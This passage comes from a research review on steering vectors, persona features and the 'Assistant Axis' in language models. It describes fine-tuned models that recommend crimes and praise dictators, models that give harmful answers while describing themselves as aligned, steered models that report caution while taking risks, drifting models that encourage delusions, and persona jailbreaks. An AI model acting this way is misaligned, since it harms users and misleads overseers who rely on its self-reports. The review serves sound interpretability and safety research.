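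| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The side effects are about as large as the intended effects, and removing the overlap barely shrinks them. Even if we count only the largest side effect, the original openness vector has a selectivity of 3.1/(3.1 + 3.5) = 0.47, and the perpendicular one has 0.49. Steering kept most of its strength this time, unlike in the 2025 study, possibly because the two studies made the vectors perpendicular in different ways. But fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 for replies steered towards openness, and from 3.8 to 2.8 for replies steered away from it.

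Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering any one trait moves the model along a broader social axis. This could happen even with perpendicular trait vectors, because vectors that are perpendicular to one another can still share a component. Suppose two trait vectors are 60 degrees apart, at (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), and the first coordinate is general pleasantness. The method Bhandari and colleagues used widens the angle symmetrically to 90 degrees, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each vector's pleasantness component falls only from 0.87 to 0.71. With five vectors sharing the axis equally, it would fall to 0.45.

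The wording of the steered replies may also explain the side effects. In an example from the 2025 study, a model steered away from conscientiousness is asked about a semester essay. Its reply starts with a plan to wing it, followed by statements that it hates essays, will probably fail and can't think straight. A fair judge would also rate that reply as neurotic. A judge may also give a generally unpleasant reply worse scores on traits it shows little evidence of. Neither study had human raters score the side effects.

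### When an overlap has little effect

PERSONA, whose vectors for the ten ends of the Big Five appeared in the last section, gives a much more favourable picture. Feng and colleagues describe their directions as approximately orthogonal, but their cosines include +0.601 for nervous with careless, +0.635 for outgoing with careless and +0.751 for calm with dependable, all too far from zero to fit that description. They argue more convincingly that the overlaps have little effect on behaviour.

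Steering with the nervous vector alone at α = 2 raised the careless score from 2.8 to 18.2. This 15.4-point side effect is 18% of the 83.8-point rise in the nervous score. Side effects were also additive. When the inventive vector alone raised the careless score by 0.7 points and the nervous vector alone raised it by 7.7, steering with both gave 11.2, exactly the baseline plus the two increases.

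The nervous vector raised the careless score by only 15 points at α = 2, while the careless vector raised it by 81 at α = 1. The cosine between the two vectors predicts a larger side effect, because if they are similar in length, adding the nervous vector twice moves the activations further along the careless direction than adding the careless vector once. For the perpendicular vectors in Llama, the side effect was larger than the cosine predicts.

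A short formula explains how it can go wrong both ways. If g_B is the gradient of trait B's score, meaning the direction in the stream that raises the score fastest, then a small push along trait A's vector changes that score by about

$$\Delta s_B \approx \alpha \, g_B \cdot v_A$$

Researchers report the cosine between v_A and v_B, the directions for two traits. But v_B is a difference between average activations, and it need not point the same way as g_B, the direction that most increases trait B. Testing whether steering along v_A changes only trait A therefore requires an experiment that scores the other traits too.

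Feng and colleagues ran another such experiment, which they call a test of causal independence. They held the outgoing vector at α = 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. They conclude that the effect on agreeableness, the target trait, is about nine times the effect on extraversion.

However, their other results suggest that the two vectors interact. Subtracting the compassionate vector on its own lowers compassion by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector also switched on, the same subtraction lowers agreeableness by only 5.7 points, from 91.0 to 85.3. Unless the two tables use different scoring, the outgoing vector offset most of the lost compassion.

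Steering can also affect behaviour outside the Big Five traits. Unsteered, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. The inventive vector raised this to 29.8% and the careless vector to 29.1%, while the consistent and nervous vectors lowered it to about 21%. A developer who wanted a more imaginative writing assistant would probably not think to check whether steering had made it less safe.

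### Steering two traits together

Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of combinations, steering Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits, each at the maximum strength of 2.5. They called a pair constructive if both traits still scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait persisted while the other fell by more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both fell by more than 20 points. They found 64 constructive pairs, 67 dominant and 40 destructive.

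All 40 destructive pairs combined two steerable traits, which the model shows little of until someone steers it. None of the 51 pairs that included a natural trait, one already strong by default, was destructive. If destructive pairs were spread evenly, about 12 of the 51 would have been. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the natural traits act as anchors.

Another possibility is that adding two full-strength vectors damages the reply regardless of which traits are involved, because the combined vector is too large. Two equal vectors at right angles add up to one 41% longer than either alone. The study didn't pair each trait vector with a random vector of the same length, which would have been a fair comparison. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also treats interference as the main obstacle to setting several traits at once. It trains each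 new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted, and the success rate on several traits drops significantly without that step.

Most researchers build a combined vector by adding single ones. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead derived single vectors from combined ones. They had a model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, then had other models play each character and fill in a questionnaire that scores eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of types, such as generating possibilities or checking logic. Psychologists have little confidence in that theory, and the paper uses it only as a set of labels.

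For a pair of tendencies, Zai and colleagues ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and subtracted the average activation of the bottom ten from that of the top ten. This gives a joint direction u₁₂ that doesn't assume anything about the single directions u₁ and u₂. They then looked for the best reconstruction:

$$u_{12} \approx w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2$$

The residual is the part of a joint direction that the single directions do not explain. For a joint direction of length one, it ranges from 0 (they explain it completely) to 1 (they explain nothing). Over twelve pairs, the residual averaged 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. Rebuilding a joint direction from two unrelated tendencies left residuals of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38 in the same three models, and rebuilding it from random vectors left 1.00.

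The joint direction is similar to its reconstruction, although Zai and colleagues call the residuals substantial. A residual of 0.38 corresponds to a cosine of 0.92 between the two. Some of the remainder may be noise, because each direction is based on only twenty characters and the joint direction uses partly different ones. The residual for unrelated pairs is 0.77. It would be close to 1 if the eight tendencies had nothing in common, so this is more evidence of a shared component. Zai and colleagues didn't steer the model with the reconstructed directions, so we don't know whether the missing part affects behaviour.

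### The same trait under another persona

Researchers normally extract trait directions while the model plays the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, repeats the extraction while a prompt has the model play other characters. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the character, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and in what steering did. The paper therefore warns that probes and steering vectors may work less well as a model moves away from the Assistant, which is when someone monitoring it would most need them.

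A persona can break a probe by shifting its readings or by changing the direction that represents the trait. Suppose the model's activations average (1, 1) for the Assistant's cold replies and (5, 1) for its warm ones. The warmth direction is then (1, 0), and a sensible threshold is a reading of 3. When the model plays a stern judge, the averages are (−1, 2) for cold replies and (1, 5) for warm ones. Both read below 3, so the probe classifies every reply as cold. Lowering the threshold to 0 fixes that, but the gap between warm and cold readings is now 2 instead of 4, because most of the judge's warmth lies along the second coordinate. Moving the threshold can't restore the lost gap, so the researcher also needs a new direction.

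Zhong and a co-author (2026) argue in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that treating refusal as a single isolated direction misses how much it depends on persona. Sturgeon, Africa and Black ask whether a model's internal representation of truth changes when the model role-plays.

At least one direction does carry over between characters, though. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* fitted linear probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, using Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and identified a preference vector that keeps tracking the model's choices even when prompts and situations change them. The two results are compatible, because a model could use one direction for "I would pick this" whatever character it is playing and still need different directions for an assertive nurse and an assertive pirate, whose assertiveness takes different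 forms. Another important difference is that the preference probe was fitted to choices rather than to descriptions of a trait.

### What a model reports and what it does

If a model has one underlying disposition to take risks, the same intervention should change both its questionnaire answers and its decisions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families.

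They measured behaviour with two gambling games. One is the card-flipping task from the opening section. In the other, each pump of a balloon earns more money until the balloon bursts and the money is lost. For self-report, they used a general Big Five questionnaire and one that asks directly about willingness to take risks. They read every answer from the probabilities of the possible answer tokens, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

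Their nine ways of extracting a risk direction fall into four families. Two use instructions for a particular game, such as to flip as many cards as possible. Two contrast situations in which the model itself chose to flip many cards with situations in which it chose to flip few, and use no description. Three use descriptions of risk-loving people, and one of these follows the persona-vector recipe. The last two use Big Five profiles that never mention risk.

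For each direction, the team subtracted the result of steering down from the result of steering up, then divided this difference by its standard deviation across random directions. They counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction.

| Source of the direction | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk) |
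| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The directions from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests on self-report and in none of 40 on behaviour. Raising the strength to up to eight times the standard setting didn't help. Directions from the model's own choices passed all 16 tests on behaviour but had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.

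Only the vectors from the game instructions affected both, and much of that effect came from surface features of the wording. For example, the instruction to flip as many cards as possible suggests large numbers as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for surface features such as quantities, task wording and answer format, and subtracted them from each vector. The instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on behaviour and no longer did better than random directions at any strength, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

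The directions that change behaviour are also nearly perpendicular to those that change self-report. Subtracting one group from the other left 92 to 102% of the original effect. But when the team removed the other directions from the model's activations at every layer, the behavioural effect of the own-choice vectors fell to 40%. The two kinds of answer may therefore share some later processing, although removing directions at every layer can also disrupt a model's ability to answer at all.

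Because the directions are separate, a researcher can steer behaviour and self-report in opposite directions. When the team blended one vector for behaviour with one for self-report, behaviour and self-report changed in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the team flipped the sign of the self-report vector, the two changed in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69 to 89%, depending on the model). A model can thus report more caution while taking more risk, so an audit that relies on a model's self-reports can be misleading.

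There is still reason to doubt that the behavioural directions represent a risk-taking disposition. Directions extracted from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. They also come from comparing boards on which the model flipped many cards with boards on which it flipped few, so they may partly encode that a board is a good bet. A vector meaning "this board is safe" would change the number of flips, but there is no reason to expect it to change how the model plays with balloons or answers a questionnaire. In that case, the gap is between the model's general self-description and its knowledge of one game, rather than between what it says about its risk-taking and a hidden risk-taking trait.

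Vectors made from descriptions can change decisions. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, for example, made a model give away more money. But giving money is almost the definition of altruism, whereas the number of cards to flip in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues depends on odds as well as on temperament. That experiment tested only risk-taking, and honesty or warmth could behave differently.

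### The same traits in another model

The audit by Zeng and colleagues can be used to compare models. Its 53 traits cover four areas: how a clinician talks to patients, how a primary-school teacher talks to pupils, how an agent handles tasks, and general traits such as sarcasm or optimism. Traits that are neither natural nor steerable count as intractable.

By default, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b both express all nine agent traits and the same six of the 17 clinician traits, including empathy and epistemic humility. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. The six clinician traits that the models express by default were all among the desirable ones. The seventh desirable trait was an exploratory style, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation, and both models show it only when steered.

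The models differ much more on general traits. Qwen3-8B has 16 steerable traits and three natural ones. Excluding evil, gpt-oss-20b has seven steerable traits, seven natural ones and four intractable ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's later training fixed gpt-oss-20b more firmly toward some traits and against others. But the two models also differ in size and architecture, and gpt-oss-20b judged both its own replies and Qwen's. If it applied different standards to the two sets, that could explain some of the difference.

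These categories describe how a trait responds to a vector, not where it is located. They are also based on the model's written answers. In the agent questions, the model reads about a situation and says how it would proceed, which is closer to answering a questionnaire than to doing a task. A model that describes itself as collaborative or ethical could still act otherwise, as the models in the gambling games did.

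Zeng and colleagues also propose a way to save computing time by predicting a trait's category from the model's score without steering. The prediction matches the full audit for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. This agreement is largely a result of how the categories are defined, because the unsteered score is part of each definition.

### Where the overlap comes from

An overlap between two trait directions could come from the examples used to extract them, from associations in the human text the model learned from, or from the model's later training. Feng and colleagues favour human text as the explanation. People often write about calm characters as dependable and anxious ones as making mistakes, so a model trained on that writing would learn to connect the traits. Bhandari and colleagues note that psychologists find a correlation between openness and extraversion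 in people, and the directions for those two traits have the highest cosine similarity in their table.

The examples alone could produce the same numbers, even if the model represents the traits separately. Suppose a model represents carelessness and nervousness by perpendicular directions c and n, each of length one. When told to be careless, it also writes nervously in 60% of its replies, and when told to be careful, it never does. The difference in mean activations between the careless and careful replies is then c + 0.6n, which has a cosine of 0.6/√1.36 = 0.51 with n, although c itself has a cosine of zero with n.

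Balanced examples would show whether the directions for carelessness and nervousness overlap only because of the examples used to find them. The researcher would collect equal numbers of replies that are careless and nervous, careless and calm, careful and nervous, and careful and calm. Nervousness then cancels out when the careful half is subtracted from the careless half. If the overlap disappears, it came from the mix of examples, and better prompts can fix it. If it remains, the model uses a common direction for the two traits.

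The existing studies used different models and different examples, so comparing them gives a rough version of this test. Both found that neuroticism goes with low conscientiousness. PERSONA reports a cosine of +0.601 between nervous and careless, and the other study reports −0.411 between neuroticism and conscientiousness. That overlap is unlikely to come from one team's prompts. The link between being outgoing and being careless is more doubtful. PERSONA reports a cosine of +0.635, but the other study found extraversion and conscientiousness almost perpendicular, at 0.036. Feng and colleagues attribute the PERSONA figure to a stereotype in the training text, but it may instead come from their prompts or their model.

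To separate the effect of human text from that of later training, a researcher could measure the cosines in checkpoints saved before assistant training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that this is practical. It tracked vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through pretraining and found them informative across checkpoints, though it does not establish how much they depend on the choice of prompts. An overlap that exists before assistant training must come from the text or from the examples, while one that appears only afterwards would suggest that assistant training linked the traits.

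The component shared by the Big Five and Jungian vectors deserves the same treatment. Making the trait vectors perpendicular to one another does not remove it, so a better experiment would remove it from every vector and score the side effects again. If steering openness then stopped lowering neuroticism, most of what looks like interference between separate traits would be movement along one shared axis. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for such axes across 240 trait vectors and across whole characters.

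## Features and axes for whole personas

If the directions for many traits share an axis, the model may be representing something larger than a single trait. A network that learns to predict novels, interviews and forum arguments has to learn which traits go together in a person. Changing one trait might therefore move the model toward a character who has that trait, and so change its other habits too. Much of the evidence for this comes from models that became broadly malicious after training on one narrow task.

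### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model, continuing its training on a small new set of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Its measured rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

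Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced the effect. Because a reward is a number, with no malicious text to copy, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something already in the model. Some of the models trained with rewards referred to a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

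Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation. A model learns many characters from its first round of training, and each later example is evidence about which of them the Assistant is. In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule. If c is a character, x a request and y the answer in the training example, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

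Here is how two examples of insecure code would change the odds among three characters, with invented numbers:

| Character | At the start | Chance of writing insecure code | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 1% | 57% | 2% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 90% | 26% | 85% |

The change is broad because the malicious character brings its other opinions with it. If the user asks for insecure code for teaching, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so their odds don't change.

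Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence. The contrast with teaching material is also less reliable than the explanation implies. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of samples after training on insecure code and in 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared in the first training step, but it was small.

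### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Leaving out constant offsets, it does this in two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(E h), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The matrix E turns the activation h into one number per feature. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder then multiplies each surviving number zᵢ by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results to get the rebuilt activation ĥ. Training adjusts E and the directions to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any token.

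The limit on active features determines what the autoencoder learns. For example, if the stream has just two numbers, an autoencoder with two active features can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the direction (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). To rebuild it exactly with only one active feature, the autoencoder needs the direction (0.6, 0.8), multiplied by 5. If (1, 0) stood for cruelty and (0, 1) for law-breaking, the autoencoder limited to one active feature would learn a single feature for cruel law-breakers instead of a separate feature for each trait.

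Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts to find. They name a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most, so its name is an interpretation.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. They expected the representations that matter for generalization to form at that stage. They then compared the chat model before and after fine-tuning:

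1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, averaged each feature's activation, and subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average.
2. They ranked the features by their average increase over nine misaligned models and kept 1,000 candidates. Each feature's number is its rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase.
3. They added each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength. For those that caused the most misalignment, they then adjusted the strength individually, allowing at most 10% of replies to be incoherent. Ten features remained.
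4. They subtracted the same ten directions from the misaligned models, which reduced misalignment, and read the texts that activated each feature.

| Feature | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| 89 | Satirical bad advice |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction |
| 340 | Sarcastic accounts of what not to do |
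| 249 | Understatement in stories |
| 269 | Scathing reviews |
| 274 | Conflict in fan fiction |
| 401 | Mixed fiction and narration |
| 573 | First-person narrative |

Only feature 10 looks much like a villain. Six of the others involve sarcasm, some only loosely, and the last three are barely more specific than storytelling. Perhaps GPT-4o gives some bad answers because it has stopped answering as the Assistant and started writing a story or a joke.

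Nine features rose more than feature 10, but none of them made the final ten. A large change in a feature is therefore a poor sign that the feature causes the behaviour, and finding the features that do depended mostly on the steering step.

### Testing the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues call feature 10 the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), especially those that assign the model a character. Adding its direction to GPT-4o produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. These results fit the name, although the individual words that activate the feature often have no obvious connection to toxicity.

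The change in feature 10's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one among the fine-tunes on synthetic data. This is partly a result of the selection method, because the team had ranked features by how much their activation increased in nine of those models. Stronger evidence is that feature 10's activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice or 75% for code. However, GPT-4o also gave some malicious and rather incoherent answers after fine-tuning on human-written data, and feature 10 was not very active in those models, so it could miss bad behaviour that arises in other ways.

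Adding the direction is enough to cause misalignment, and subtracting it suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned models. As with single traits, the subtraction result is weaker evidence that the direction is necessary than an ablation result would be.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models and found that a feature can cause misalignment without being needed for it. They steered with about 30 hand-picked features per model, and 20% of these caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to put the model into an "evil" mode. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. But in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably restore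 alignment in models fine-tuned in different fields. They could also reduce misalignment by adding features that fine-tuning had suppressed, such as those for safety and empathy.

In the same study, Vetter and colleagues also steered random features. For three of the models, they drew 50 features at random from the 200 that had increased most. The average misalignment rate was 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the hand-picked features. The content of a feature therefore matters, but even most of the hand-picked features had little effect.

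Nadaf ran a stricter test of necessity. The model read the same replies twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected the change in the described speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find four directions for each of four fields, and the sets overlapped far more than random sets would. Nadaf then removed these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

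This is good evidence that one model needs these directions to become misaligned, which is different from needing them once it is misaligned. The intervention wasn't selective for the broad change, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. It may have prevented the broad change by blocking everything the model would have learned from that training.

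Feature 10 is also only partly selective. When Wang and colleagues scored different kinds of bad behaviour separately, feature 10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while feature 31 did increase factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of active features. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature. No model's behaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

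### Undoing the change

A small amount of training data can be enough to remove broad misalignment that a small amount caused. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on secure code after it had learned to write insecure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. They give the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, though 35 steps of four would make 140. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score nearly as much, to 0.5%.

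But some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that unrelated good examples mainly restore the model's usual character, and leave more of the habit of writing insecure code in place than secure code examples do. This fits the persona explanation, because good examples from any field should count as evidence that the Assistant is decent.

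### What the number ten depends on

Wang and colleagues found ten features linked to malice in GPT-4o, but that number depends on how they searched. They looked only at features whose activation rose after fine-tuning, so they would have missed a safety feature that fine-tuning switched off. They tested features one at a time, so they would also have missed features that work only in combination. A stricter limit on incoherence would probably have left fewer than ten.

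They also looked at only the middle layer, so they could not tell which earlier layers produced the toxic persona. Vetter and colleagues also found working features only in middle layers, but they concentrated their steering there.

The number of features also depends on the dictionary. As the toy example showed, the same activation can use one feature in one dictionary and two in another. The ten features in GPT-4o have directions more similar to one another than random directions are, so a smaller autoencoder might have merged several of the sarcastic ones. Marks and colleagues report that the "evil" persona vector splits into finer features, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. Soligo and colleagues didn't use an autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team found a single direction by taking the difference in mean activations between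 misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

One direction and ten features can both correctly describe the same shift. A few directions in the middle of the network have a large effect on misalignment and exist before the harmful fine-tuning, and this result doesn't depend on a dictionary.

The origin of those directions is less clear. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated their features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories in the training text may explain why the features exist. But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

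### Whether there is one misaligned character

A model fine-tuned on bad data can give harmful answers and still describe itself as aligned, which would be surprising if it had taken on a malicious persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether it was more like a clearly aligned AI or a clearly misaligned one. Models trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, yet they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

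The models in the second group also failed to identify their harmful answers as their own. When shown one of its own replies next to an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own 97% of the time if the reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model, much like the directions for risk-taking and for reporting it.

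These results are evidence against the idea that a single malicious character takes over whenever a model learns something bad. They don't rule out that the model is playing some character, because a dishonest villain would also claim to be good. But if the persona account fits both a model that admits to being bad and one that denies it, the account doesn't firmly predict how a model will describe itself.

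Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave questionnaires to models that were playing assigned roles. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave more extreme answers, and the same role's answers to a repeated question varied more. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different roles also varied along fewer dimensions than before fine-tuning. On this account, what looks like a switch to a bad character is partly a loss of detail in all the characters.

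### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can also try to locate a model's normal character instead of looking for bad ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 275 archetypes, from editors and jesters to ghosts and hive minds, in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used much the same method as for trait vectors, with 1,200 replies per archetype and activations from the middle layer. They computed separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so one archetype could have two, and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

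They then applied principal component analysis to these vectors. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters. This persona space is much smaller than the whole activation space. Its components explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects what the reply is about and how it is worded.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two models in how strongly each role lines up with it. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie towards the other. The default Assistant is 3% of the way in from the professional end. On the other leading components, it is well away from both ends.

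The choice of archetypes affects this result. Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most in the sample, and a list that includes leviathans and wraiths will produce an axis from the fantastical to the ordinary. A list of 275 office jobs might have a different first component. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete, and they define the Assistant Axis without relying on the component:

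$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

The first term is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and the second is the average of the R vectors for full role-play. This is the difference-in-means recipe with "being the Assistant" as the trait. The resulting vector's cosine with the first component at the middle layer was above 0.71 in every model.

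Lu and colleagues repeated the component analysis on 240 traits. The first component had conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. It resembles the shared axis that the overlaps among Big Five vectors suggested. If the two axes are the same, making a model calmer may partly mean making it more like the Assistant, but nobody has compared the vectors directly.

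### The axis before assistant training

Something like the axis exists in base models, before they have been trained to be an Assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the role-play replies through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly identical components. They also added the axis to two base models while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing towards the Assistant end led to completions that described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Completions about the speaker's traits mentioned friendliness and helpfulness more often.

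The two tests suggest that later training placed the Assistant among helpful human characters the model already represented, and added facts such as that it is an AI. They don't show that a base model has its own Assistant, because the texts or the axis came from the chat version.

### Steering and drift

Steering away from the Assistant makes a model take on assigned roles more completely. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its real name. With some steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with a decade of experience. With more, it wrote about praying to the god of code. Qwen most often invented human lives, Gemma usually took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both. Only the Assistant end of the axis is therefore well defined, since the other end is just whatever the remaining characters have in common.

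Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful role. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time. The steered models usually engaged with the request but redirected it towards something harmless.

A model can also move along the axis without anyone steering it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but moved substantially away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In individual conversations, models that had drifted encouraged a user's delusions or failed to recognise that a user was suicidal.

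The latest user message affects drift most, although the term suggests a slow slide. The content of a user's message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reading had moved since the previous reply. A practical question could bring a model back towards the Assistant. *Persistent Personas* (2025) describes the reverse of drift, in which a model starts in its assigned persona but loses it by the end of a long task-focused dialogue.

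The reading is a useful but incomplete warning sign. In a test with Qwen, low readings on one turn correlated with harmful answers on the next, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. Farther from that end, harm depended on the character. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally unlike the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

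### How activation capping works

Constant steering pushes every reply, including those that need no correction. Activation capping changes an activation only if its reading falls below a threshold τ:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along it. If this component is above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, so the method sets a floor, despite its name.

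For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2. The activation (3, 1) has a reading of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so it stays unchanged. The activation (1, 0.5) has a reading of 1. The minimum is then −1, so the formula adds v once, which gives (1.6, 1.3) and a reading of 2.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the readings from their role-play and default replies, which is close to the Assistant's own average. They had to cap several layers at once, and the best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The team chose the settings using these same tests, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

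The fall of nearly 60% in harmful answers is good evidence that leaving the Assistant region contributes to these failures, but more than 40% remained. A model can evidently give a harmful answer while its position on the axis is normal. Lu and colleagues think it likely that a single direction misses part of the persona and that some of the persona exists in the weights without appearing in the activations.

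The benchmark scores show that capping preserves general ability, but it doesn't isolate any single trait. Transparent, grounded and flexible all point towards the Assistant end, and steering one base model along the axis also made its self-descriptions less extraverted and less neurotic. The axis could help keep a model in its usual character, but it affects too many traits to change only that character's warmth.

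The axis is more stable than most single-trait vectors. Lu and colleagues found it in three model families, and the same topics caused drift whichever of three language models played the user. However, the models they studied are all mid-sized and do no extended reasoning before answering, and the users were simulated.

### Personas as the main level of description

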